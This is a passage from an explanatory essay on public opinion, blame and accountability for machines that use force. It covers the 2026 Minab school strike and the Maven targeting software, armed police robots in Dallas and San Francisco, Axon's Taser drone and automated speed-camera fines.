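People were much stricter about the general principle than about a specific system. Americans' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet they rated the system that makes such decisions 4.31. This may be because it was described as a defence system that destroyed "enemy units" on a battlefield without civilians. People also often depart from a principle they accept in the abstract when they judge a particular case, as Carlsmith found with deterrence.

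Jungherr and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predict support for the six uses together. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy to grow. Each extra point on the seven-point measure of this belief went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference (−0.01). People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive (0.10), perhaps because they thought their own country needed to have such a dangerous technology.

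Principled opposition did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system. With the predictors on a common scale, its coefficient was −0.17 for that system alone, compared with −0.02 for the six uses together. The coefficient for perceived benefits was still more than four times as large, at 0.74. Even for a machine that kills without human intervention, people's general opinion of AI predicts their answer better than their opinion of killing by machine does. These are correlations from a single survey, and enthusiasm for technology could be affecting both sets of answers.

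*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a survey of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons was higher among people who supported AI in general and among those who viewed militarism favourably. Telling some participants that rivals or allies were already developing the weapons also increased their support. Fear of falling behind can evidently reduce the public's reluctance, even when nobody has committed a wrong.

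Jungherr and colleagues did not include blame or retributiveness among their predictors. Someone who rated autonomous weapons "morally unacceptable" might have been thinking of the lack of anyone to blame, the lack of a human punisher, or neither. Retributiveness may still have influenced the results indirectly, because hawks were more favourable to military AI and Liberman's work links hawkishness to retributiveness. People who most want wrongdoers to suffer may therefore be more willing than others to let machines kill.

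## The Minab school strike and the demand for a responsible human

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. American officers had used AI-enabled software to help choose targets for the opening attack, so Minab raises the same question that Kneer and Christen asked volunteers about imaginary victims. The case bears only on the demand for a culprit, and not on the demand for a human punisher, because nobody was trying to punish the children.

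### What Maven did

The software is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets and help rank ways of attacking them (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month.

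The mistake began with outdated US military records, which still labelled the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Guard's navy, but satellite images showed that it had gained new walls and its own entrance. Bloomberg's investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, found that Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

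CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military's databases flagged intelligence about possible Iranian targets as badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed the flags for "expediency". They were in a hurry to provide targets for the start of the war.

The main dispute is over how much Maven contributed. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were at fault. The compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. But by September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) had reported that Pentagon investigators blamed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as well as old intelligence and old satellite images.

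These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People had mislabeled the school, Maven passed the label on as a recommendation, and officers acted on it. Nobody knows whether the officers would have checked more carefully if a colleague had made the recommendation, so nobody can tell how many of the deaths to attribute to the software.

Maven seems to have repeated information from a database, and nobody has reported that it misread a picture of the school. Its record at recognising objects therefore has limited relevance here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%.

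### The missing report

Central Command had good evidence within a week that the US was responsible. Cohen reports that the first two stages of its standard damage assessment indicated this. By early July, no one had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency normally conducts. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. But another US official told CNN that the Pentagon had replaced the third stage with an independent investigation.

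An officer from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. The official said the delay was needed to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump told Fox News in the summer, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Most of what the public knows about Maven's part in the strike therefore comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want to shift blame from themselves, their colleagues or a program they like.

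### Candidates for blame

Futurism recounts that Trump first blamed Iran, claiming that it had killed its own children. He later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

Suspicion also fell quickly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which had just quarreled publicly with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude had not drawn up the target lists. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played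 in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

Attention then moved to Palantir. The company says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Even so, it has started to advertise its concern for civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this with the challenge the company expects in a divided Washington.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon rather than the technology, saying the department had stopped trying to prevent this kind of error. Under President Biden, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the offices. When CNN asked the Defense Department about the strike, an official said only that the investigation was continuing.

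In the first weeks, people looked for a culprit, as Danaher predicted, and some suspected the machine. According to GZERO Media, a group of Democrats in Congress called for an investigation into whether the military had used Maven, even though the reports pointed to old intelligence. Most later criticism, however, has been of commanders and Hegseth, which fits the experiments in which people blamed a human with a clear duty more than a robot.

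It is harder to say that the critics want retribution. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, asking what had happened, what had gone wrong and what the department was doing to stop it happening again. In June some senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Losing the funds would have hurt him a little, but the aim was to get the report, and the block would have ended once he supplied it.

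More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked in March whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that it was one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that Ryan Costello, policy director of the National Iranian American Council, called the strike both a crime and "entirely preventable". An attempt to impeach Hegseth also failed, according to the headline of Turse (2026), *Humanitarian Orgs Demand Answers on Yemen War After Hegseth Impeachment Fails*, but legislators have many reasons to want a defence secretary gone during an unpopular war.

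Nobody seems to have published a poll asking whom Americans blame for the Minab strike or whether they want anyone punished. The politicians' letters are weak evidence of public opinion, because the politicians belong to the opposition, wrote in an election year, and could not easily demand a particular officer's trial while the Pentagon kept the officers' names secret. A demand for information may lead to a demand for punishment, or information may be all that most people want.

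### "A human makes the final decision"

Less than two weeks into the war, Cooper praised the AI tools that let American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes him as adding, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." In October the retired general David Petraeus, who had no published findings to draw on, said he believed that a person had made the final decision at Minab.

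Leaders have good reasons to give this answer. Fully autonomous killing is the least popular military use of AI in every country that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, and the answer places Maven outside that category. It also protects the program, because if a person decided, the remedy for a bad strike is a more careful person, and the military can keep the software. Leaders who give this answer also seem to promise that someone will be held responsible for the deaths.

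So far it has not kept that promise, because nobody has named the human who made the decision. A parent in Minab who is told only that "a human decided" still doesn't know whom to hold responsible.

Naming someone might not be fair, either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. These operators protect the technological system by taking the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over what it did. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had come to rely on automation, lost control of the aircraft and received much of the blame.

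Suppose an officer has two hundred proposed targets to approve before morning. The screen shows each target's location, a label and a recommended weapon. She has no recent photographs and no one to ask about schools, and she knows her superiors will notice if her list is short. She approves all two hundred, and one is a school. She made the final decision in the sense that the missile would not have been launched without her approval. But she had no practical way to tell the school from the other 199 targets, so a court that punished her as if she had chosen to bomb a school would be punishing the wrong person.

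Human authorisation does more than this only if the person approving has enough time and information to find a mistake and enough authority to refuse. Jungherr and colleagues similarly distinguish a human who is formally "in the loop" from one who understands the system and can step in. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who spoke to O'Connor, thinks military operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though this exaggerates the pressure because many people worked at once and had prepared many of the targets in advance. Albergotti's sources describe a further human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

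Even plenty of time may not help if people defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Crootof considers it a primary cause of the 1988 disaster in which the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the symbol. O'Connor describes the same event as a case without AI, in which investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Both descriptions can be true, but blaming "human error" can easily obscure the machine's contribution.

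In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes how the same thing could happen with AI. If machines start to make the real decisions, human commanders become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", and the operators below them cannot in practice intervene. Senior leaders can plead that they did not know enough or lacked control, so the people at the bottom are held accountable. Filler thinks responsibility remains, and compares a commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because building a competent crew was her job.

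On the reported facts, it is fair to blame the senior commanders for the Minab strike. They had warnings that the intelligence was old and could have waited for someone to check it, but they chose speed. The analysts and reviewers below them are the ones at risk of being blamed unfairly and ending up in the crumple zone. Blaming "thousands of people who gather intelligence", as Albergotti does, is unlikely to send any of them to prison, but it obscures the commanders' decision.

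The military may not always be able to establish what part a machine played. When the monitoring group Airwars investigated a man's death in American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Filler expects AI to make this easier to trace, because software can log what information it used and which options people rejected. He adds that a log is only evidence, and that someone still has to use it to hold a commander to account. The Pentagon could also withhold a log, as it withheld a finished report for seven months.

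### Rules that require human judgement

The main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

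The directive does not require a human to authorise each attack, although politicians and journalists often suppose it does. An officer can exercise judgement in advance by choosing where a weapon will operate, for how long and against what. Filler reports that the US and several allies increasingly define control as whether a system keeps to its commander's intent, not whether someone can interrupt it. In his view, the commander who sets a weapon's limits remains responsible for whatever it does within them.

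This gives investigators someone to question. The directive contains no penalties of its own, so it leaves open whether they can punish that person. It would also have made little difference at Minab, because it regulates weapons and not the software that recommends targets to people. Under the directive, a cruise missile that flies to the coordinates an officer gave it is not acting autonomously.

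On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

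Governments in the Geneva talks had already adopted guiding principles in 2019, one of which is that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under that principle, a general could not escape accountability by saying that the computer did it. But he could still say that he had made an honest mistake, and neither the principle nor the November decision provides for a court to decide whether he had. Unless the experts add duties for named people and penalties for neglecting them, the text will ensure that a person is involved but leave any punishment to existing law.

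Crootof explains that nobody is criminally liable for a war crime unless somebody acted wilfully. She thinks this standard is right, but it means that nobody is criminally liable for an accident. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can count as wilful. If it can, the warnings that commanders bypassed at Minab and the UN mission's finding become very important. An American court martial can also punish an officer for neglecting his duties without proof that he meant any harm, although the penalties are much lighter than for murder.

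Compensation is no easier to get than punishment, although Danaher treated it as the easier problem. Crootof points out that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, and that neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war. At present, a grieving family in Minab may have no one to hold responsible and receive no money. Crootof proposes new ways to compensate civilians, partly because a payment would formally recognise what had happened to them.

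Earlier strikes suggest that having a human decide to fire does little to guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. In 2015 an American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime. In 2021 a strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The navy did not discipline the captain of the *Vincennes* either, and later gave him a medal for his period in command. Everyone knew that people had decided to fire in these cases, yet no one went to prison. Autonomous weapons would widen this long-standing gap between what victims want and what courts provide.

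### Should public revulsion count?

Sparrow's 2007 argument was about who could answer for a robot's crimes, but in *Robots and Respect* (2016) he makes a different case against autonomous weapons. He argues that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Societies disagree about how to treat a corpse, but someone who knowingly breaks his own society's rules shows contempt for the dead. Similarly, if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person's life as worthless, then an army that sends one expresses that attitude. Sparrow thinks this revulsion is strong and common enough to justify trying to ban the weapons, though he admits it could fade as people get used to them.

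Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied that an attitude deserves weight only if sound moral reasons support it. If an army's soldiers would feel degraded by being killed by women, for example, their enemy still has no duty to keep its female soldiers at home. But this requirement is too strict, because people often have reason to respect customs that have no particular basis. A visitor can have reason to take off her shoes at the door without being convinced that shoes are unclean.

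A better reply is that public revulsion is a reason against autonomous weapons, but not a strong one. A firefighter should keep his boots on even in a house where dinner guests should take off their shoes. Courtesy and rescue can both be ways of respecting people, but saving lives matters more when they conflict. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a human pilot, an army that rejected it to spare the public's feelings would let more civilians die for the sake of a convention.

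This seems right, at least where the weapon really is safer. Sparrow's factual premise is also doubtful. In the Ipsos poll of 26 countries, about 40% of respondents both opposed autonomous weapons and said the weapons would cross a moral line. That is a lot of people, but too few for a convention that nearly everyone shares. And many of the Americans whom Rosendorf and colleagues studied chose the autonomous drone once it was safer for civilians.

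This kind of revulsion is separate from the desire for retribution. It is about how an army treats the person it kills, and someone can feel it without wanting anybody to suffer afterwards. Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision is a reasonable answer to people revolted by machines that kill on their own, but not to people who want to know which human decided.

### Does opinion move leaders?

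Politicians respond to public opinion about war. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) reports experiments with current and former members of Israel's parliament. The politicians were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it, and they expected defying the public to hurt them politically. But the experiments were about whether to fight, and voters may be much less attentive to which software an army uses.

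At Minab, public opinion seems to have influenced what leaders disclosed more than what they did. Officials who planned to withhold the report until after an election presumably thought it would lose them votes. They may have been right to worry, since O'Connor writes that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats. But voters had many other reasons to dislike the war, including its length and the effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, so the result doesn't show what they thought of Maven.

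In March, while the investigation was under way, the Pentagon made its Maven software a "program of record", which is meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the armed forces, Brian Hudson reports in Foreign Policy in Focus. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts concluded that the military needed more AI, because an automatic check against a public map could have flagged the school for human review. Such a check is a sensible way to prevent errors, but it would not satisfy people who want someone to blame.

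Officers might restrain the use of AI where voters do not. The Dutch defence staff whom Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed trusted an autonomous drone less than a human-operated one, and opposition in Carpenter's American poll was especially high in the military. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that the armed forces risk relying too much on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review". These opinions are about reliability and control, and no survey seems to have asked officers whether they would refuse a system because they, or the public, would have nobody to punish when it failed.

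An officer who expects to be the crumple zone has a more selfish reason to object, since he could lose his career over a recommendation he had no time to check. He would have little reason to worry if he could count on his superiors to protect him, as superiors mostly protected officers after the earlier strikes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, and so they don't get them.

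## Armed police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

In 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. In late 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, voted to let police do much the same thing, then reversed itself a week later after protests. In both cities, officers controlled the robots remotely, and a human commander had the authority to decide whether to kill. The cases therefore bear on how people feel about police killing from a distance, and on whether it matters to them that the target is a known killer, but not on how people react when a machine decides to use force.

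### Dallas

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist angry about police shootings of black men, opened fire as a protest against such shootings was ending. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reports that he killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. He hid in a community college and held off the police for hours while they tried to negotiate by telephone. Eventually the police chief, David Brown, had his officers attach a pound of the explosive C4 to a bomb-disposal robot and send it down a long hallway towards him. The explosion killed Johnson, the first person an American police department had killed this way.

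Brown later said of the improvised plan, "It had never been tried, never been thought of," according to the Dallas Observer. But he took personal responsibility for it within three days. *Dallas police chief defends use of robot to kill gunman* (McGurty, 2016) reports that he told CNN he had approved the plan and "would do it again", because any hesitation would have given Johnson a chance to harm more officers. Unlike the parents in Minab, the public could easily find out which human had made the decision.

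The district attorney took the case to a grand jury, as her office did with every police shooting, and the jurors declined to bring charges in January 2018. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. The public therefore did not learn whether Brown had been right that he could wait no longer.

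New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, defended the Dallas police by pointing out that Johnson had killed five officers, and added "God bless 'em". Other current and former law enforcement officials thought using the robot blurred the line between policing and war, and some critics would have preferred that the police negotiate longer or use a sniper. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often opposes the police in court, accepted that using a lethal robot might be appropriate in extraordinary cases. It worried mainly that police would use robots too often once the machines became cheap and common.

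Nobody seems to have polled Americans about the Dallas robot. Three political scientists concluded in Good Authority's *This one chart shows what Americans believe about protests and police responses* that Americans would accept killer police robots in response to a targeted assassination. They relied on a survey of 1,200 people from the previous October, which had not mentioned robots. Respondents compared something protesters might do with something police might do and said which was more severe. They rated shooting people with live ammunition as about as severe as throwing stones or petrol bombs, and the researchers inferred that people would see the shooting as a reasonable response.

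That inference is weak, because someone can think arson is as bad as a shooting without wanting the police to shoot arsonists. The researchers also found that African Americans rated all the police actions as more severe than white and Hispanic respondents did. A national average would have hidden this disagreement, which mattered a great deal in Dallas.

### San Francisco

San Francisco's supervisors had to consider the subject because a new state law, Assembly Bill 481, requires California police departments to list their military-style equipment and have elected officials approve how they use it. The police department's first draft did not mention robots using force, according to OPB's *San Francisco considers allowing law enforcement robots to use lethal force* (2022). Supervisor Aaron Peskin added the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police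 crossed it out and proposed allowing robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk.

On 29 November 2022, the board approved a version of the police proposal by eight votes to three. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise a robot to kill. The San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to arm robots with guns, but wanted to be able to use an explosive charge to break into a building or incapacitate a dangerous person inside. It owned 17 robots, five of which did not work.

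San Francisco's policy let officers use a robot to kill only if they had tried other ways of stopping the suspect, or had "evaluated" them and concluded they would not work. Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed requiring officers to try the alternatives first, but the board refused, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the policy.

The police reasonably replied that they could already use lethal force when lives were at imminent risk. The policy would only have added another way of using it. They suggested that a robot might have helped in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, when a man fired on a crowd from his hotel room. Supervisor Dean Preston answered that setting off a bomb inside a hotel would probably have been a bad idea.

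The following Monday, the three supervisors who had voted against the policy joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. Some protesters held signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." The next day the board banned robots from using deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). The ban passed eight to three after five supervisors changed sides, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*. The board then unanimously passed the wider equipment policy, including the ban.

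The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) contains the final rule: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." This is narrower than Peskin's original sentence, which would have ruled out any use of robots for force against a person.

### Did the known killer make the difference?

The outcomes may have differed because only Dallas had a culprit. Johnson had just murdered five people, so those who heard about the robot could feel that he got what he deserved. San Franciscans were considering a power that police might use on anyone. This would fit Stein's finding that vengeful Americans are more supportive of a drone strike on a terrorist leader, and Bratton's comment sounds like an example of it.

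However, Johnson was also dangerous, and the danger he posed explains the reaction to his death at least as well as his guilt does. Brown defended the bomb as a way of protecting his officers. If Johnson had run out of ammunition, thrown his rifle out of a window and refused to leave the building, he would have deserved punishment just as much, but the police would have had no need to blow him up. Anyone who still approved of the bomb would be approving of retribution rather than protection, but nobody has asked the public about such a case.

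Officials sometimes give both reasons. *Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023) gives the example of the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. President Trump said the strike would save American lives and "deliver American justice", and later wrote that it did not really matter whether an attack had been imminent, because of Soleimani's "horrible past". But American law does not let police officers kill a suspect because he deserves it, so Brown could hardly have given that reason even if he had felt that way.

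San Francisco's police had also described a guilty target. PERF's *Controversy Over Police Robots in San Francisco, and More* (2022), a newsletter from an association of police leaders, reports that their chief, William Scott, said a robot would be a last resort against someone putting lives at risk "or the person who has taken those lives". The Las Vegas gunman was as guilty as Johnson, so if picturing a murderer were enough to reassure people, this should have reassured them. However, an imaginary murderer in San Francisco presumably arouses less anger than a real one who has just killed local police officers.

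A better explanation is that Dallas faced an emergency, while San Francisco was making a standing rule. People in Dallas heard about the robot after Johnson was dead, and had no vote to influence. San Franciscans had a week between two votes and a clear demand to make of eight named politicians. A rule also covers future cases that nobody can foresee, including those where the police have the wrong person or exaggerate the danger. After Dallas, the ACLU allowed for extraordinary cases but feared routine use, which shows how someone could accept the use of the robot in Dallas and still reject the San Francisco rule.

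The way California's law worked elsewhere supports this explanation. In an account published by the ACLU of Northern California, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigned against the robots, reported that elected officials across the state rarely limited police equipment unless residents organised against it, in conservative Orange County as well as liberal Los Angeles. San Francisco's first vote was therefore fairly typical, but the protest was unusual. If Dallas had held a public vote on armed robots the year before Johnson's attack, it might have gone either way.

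San Francisco's liberal politics probably made it easier for opponents to organise, but they cannot fully explain the reversal, because the same board had approved the policy a week earlier. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who switched, said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Police in Oakland had wanted to arm robots with shotguns, but chose pepper spray instead after public opposition.

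Distrust of the police was clearly important to the opponents. Preston was shocked that the board would let police kill with robots just two years after the country had recognised that they were killing people without justification, according to KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Letting SFPD Deploy Robots That Use Lethal Force*. According to campaigners' figures, San Francisco's police were 9.7 times more likely to kill a black person than a white one from 2013 to 2021. The campaigners argued that robots would make this worse by letting officers kill "impersonally and at a distance". In Dallas, the police were the victims of the attack, which must have won them sympathy.

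The worry about distance has some support in psychology. A post on Duck of Minerva cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which distance changed people's judgments of whether harming someone was permissible. The post suggests that officers under stress might therefore use a robot more lethally than they would use a gun. But a robot could also make officers less likely to kill, because an officer who is in no danger can wait. Dallas is a single case, and San Francisco's police never used a robot to kill anyone, so neither city shows which effect is stronger.

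Finally, some protesters may have feared that remote control was only a first step. Their signs referred to films in which robots decide for themselves, and headlines about "Robocop" also gave the impression that the police robots would be autonomous. PERF complained that the press had badly distorted the policy. But the organised opposition did not depend on fear of autonomy. In 2021, before either vote, EFF had argued that police should not arm robots or drones at all, whether a person or an AI controlled them.

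Dallas police used an armed robot in an emergency, while San Francisco police sought a permanent power to use them. That difference, together with distrust of the police, is enough to explain why the public reacted differently. Johnson's guilt may have made people more forgiving in Dallas, but it isn't needed to explain the reactions.

### Axon's Taser drone

Another armed machine failed in 2022, even though its intended target was easy to hate. After mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a "non-lethal, remotely-operated TASER drone system" (ADN America, 2022). The drones would wait in schools and other public places and stun an attacker. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that they could save lives.

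Axon had an ethics board of outside experts on technology, policing and privacy. A few weeks before Axon announced its plan on 2 June, the board had voted 8–4 against even a small trial of Taser drones, in which police would use a drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The announced plan was much larger, and Axon had not consulted the board about it. Four days after the announcement, nine of the 13 members resigned, and Axon paused development.

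This fits poorly with the idea that people accept remote force once they can picture a guilty target. Few people seem more deserving of a painful shock than someone shooting children, the Taser would probably not kill him, and a human would operate the drone. The members who resigned were concerned about people other than the shooter. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to filling public places with cameras under constant AI monitoring, which they expected to harm people of colour and others whom police already watch too closely. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings.

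These were experts, and parents might have reacted differently. Even among the experts, four of the 12 who voted were willing to try the narrower version. Axon also stayed interested in the technology and later bought a company that makes military drones, according to the headline of Reilly's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

### What the objectors asked for

The objectors in San Francisco and at Axon did not ask for anyone to be punished, because no robot or drone had hurt anyone yet. In Dallas, a robot had killed the sniper, but Brown's prompt admission made clear who was responsible, and critics mainly objected to the precedent. A headline on the Associated Press' 2018 report *No Charges for Officers Involved In Death of Dallas Sniper* described activists as still concerned about the use of a lethal robot, rather than about the failure to charge Brown.

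The campaigners wanted elected officials to decide whether the police should have the weapon at all. They did not ask for human authorisation, which they already had. San Francisco's police offered to let only three senior commanders approve a killing. PERF praised this as accountability, but the campaigners dismissed it as a "perfunctory check" that left the police free to authorise themselves. Military leaders who answer criticism of AI by promising that a human will make the final decision would have struggled to persuade them, since everyone in San Francisco knew, or could have known, that a human would make this one.

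Ronen's amendment was a compromise that would have let officers use a robot to kill once they had tried everything else. When the amendment failed, the opponents pressed for and won a complete ban on deadly robots. EFF wanted to go further and ban even tear gas on police robots.

A lawyer named Moyer came closest to demanding a human punisher. According to TheBlaze's *San Francisco police seek approval to use robots to deploy lethal force*, Moyer objected to robots that could "execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge". Moyer was treating the robot's target as someone facing punishment, and wanted the people who normally decide on punishment to be involved. But an officer who shoots a suspect also acts without a trial, so the objection is to police killing suspects, and the robot matters because it might make that easier.

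### Armed police machines in 2026

San Francisco's ban is still in force. In 2025, the only robots that officers used outside training were small ones that they throw into buildings to look around, which they used seven times, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025*. The department reported no complaints or injuries. It held two community meetings about its equipment and received no public feedback at either, which suggests that the people who stopped the armed robots had little interest in unarmed ones.

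Elsewhere in the United States, few laws limit armed police drones and robots. Matthew Guariglia of EFF writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) that lawmakers and residents are discovering that "there are no laws protecting them" from these machines. That is too sweeping, since San Francisco has a ban, but the ban doesn't protect people in other cities. In June 2026, EFF warned that companies were moving to exploit the lax rules. It asked cities and states not to buy armed machines, and to forbid police drones and robots from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers.

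Unarmed police drones are spreading quickly. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American police, fire and other emergency agencies had cleared a regulatory hurdle to sending drones ahead of their staff to film the scene when someone calls for help, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Arming a drone would be a much smaller step for a department that already has drones and pilots and uses them routinely, so campaigners want a law first.

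Public opinion in San Francisco has apparently become friendlier to police technology. In April 2022, Tulchin Research (2022) polled 372 likely voters there for the ACLU and found strong opposition to giving the police more access to cameras. In July 2026, 72% of 662 voters polled supported police using drones and cameras in an active investigation after an emergency call (GrowSF, *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras*, 2026). Campaign groups commissioned both polls, and the questions covered different powers, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But voters did approve wider police use of drones in a 2024 referendum.

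The ban on deadly robots might now be easier to repeal if distrust of the police was the main reason for it. The two polls don't show whether it would be, because neither included a question about weapons. A voter may want a drone to follow a fleeing burglar but not want it to carry a bomb. Recent surveys don't seem to have covered whether Americans would accept an armed police robot, or whether that would depend on what the target had done.

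## Automated penalties: speed cameras and Robodebt

Armed police robots are rare, but machines help to penalise people every day. Britain has had speed cameras since 1992, and few of the drivers they catch insist on being fined by a police officer in person. Robodebt, an Australian programme that used computers to demand money from welfare recipients, led to a royal commission, a corruption investigation and the largest class action settlement in the country's history. The difference in reactions suggests that people do not simply object to being penalised by a machine.

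### How a camera fine works

In New York City, a roadside sensor measures each car's speed, and if the car is going more than ten miles an hour over the limit, a camera photographs its number plate. A technician employed by the city inspects the images and signs a sworn certificate that they show a violation. The city then mails the car's registered owner a notice demanding $50. The owner can pay or ask for a hearing and argue, for instance, that a thief was driving.

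New York law treats a speed-camera fine as a civil charge on the car's owner. It is not a conviction, it adds no points to anyone's licence, and insurers cannot use it to raise premiums. This is mostly for a practical reason: the state can't convict someone of speeding without showing that they were driving, and a photograph of a number plate identifies only the car. The city charges the owner, as it would for a parking ticket, so it doesn't have to find out who was driving. But it gives up any claim that the owner did wrong, since someone else may have been driving.

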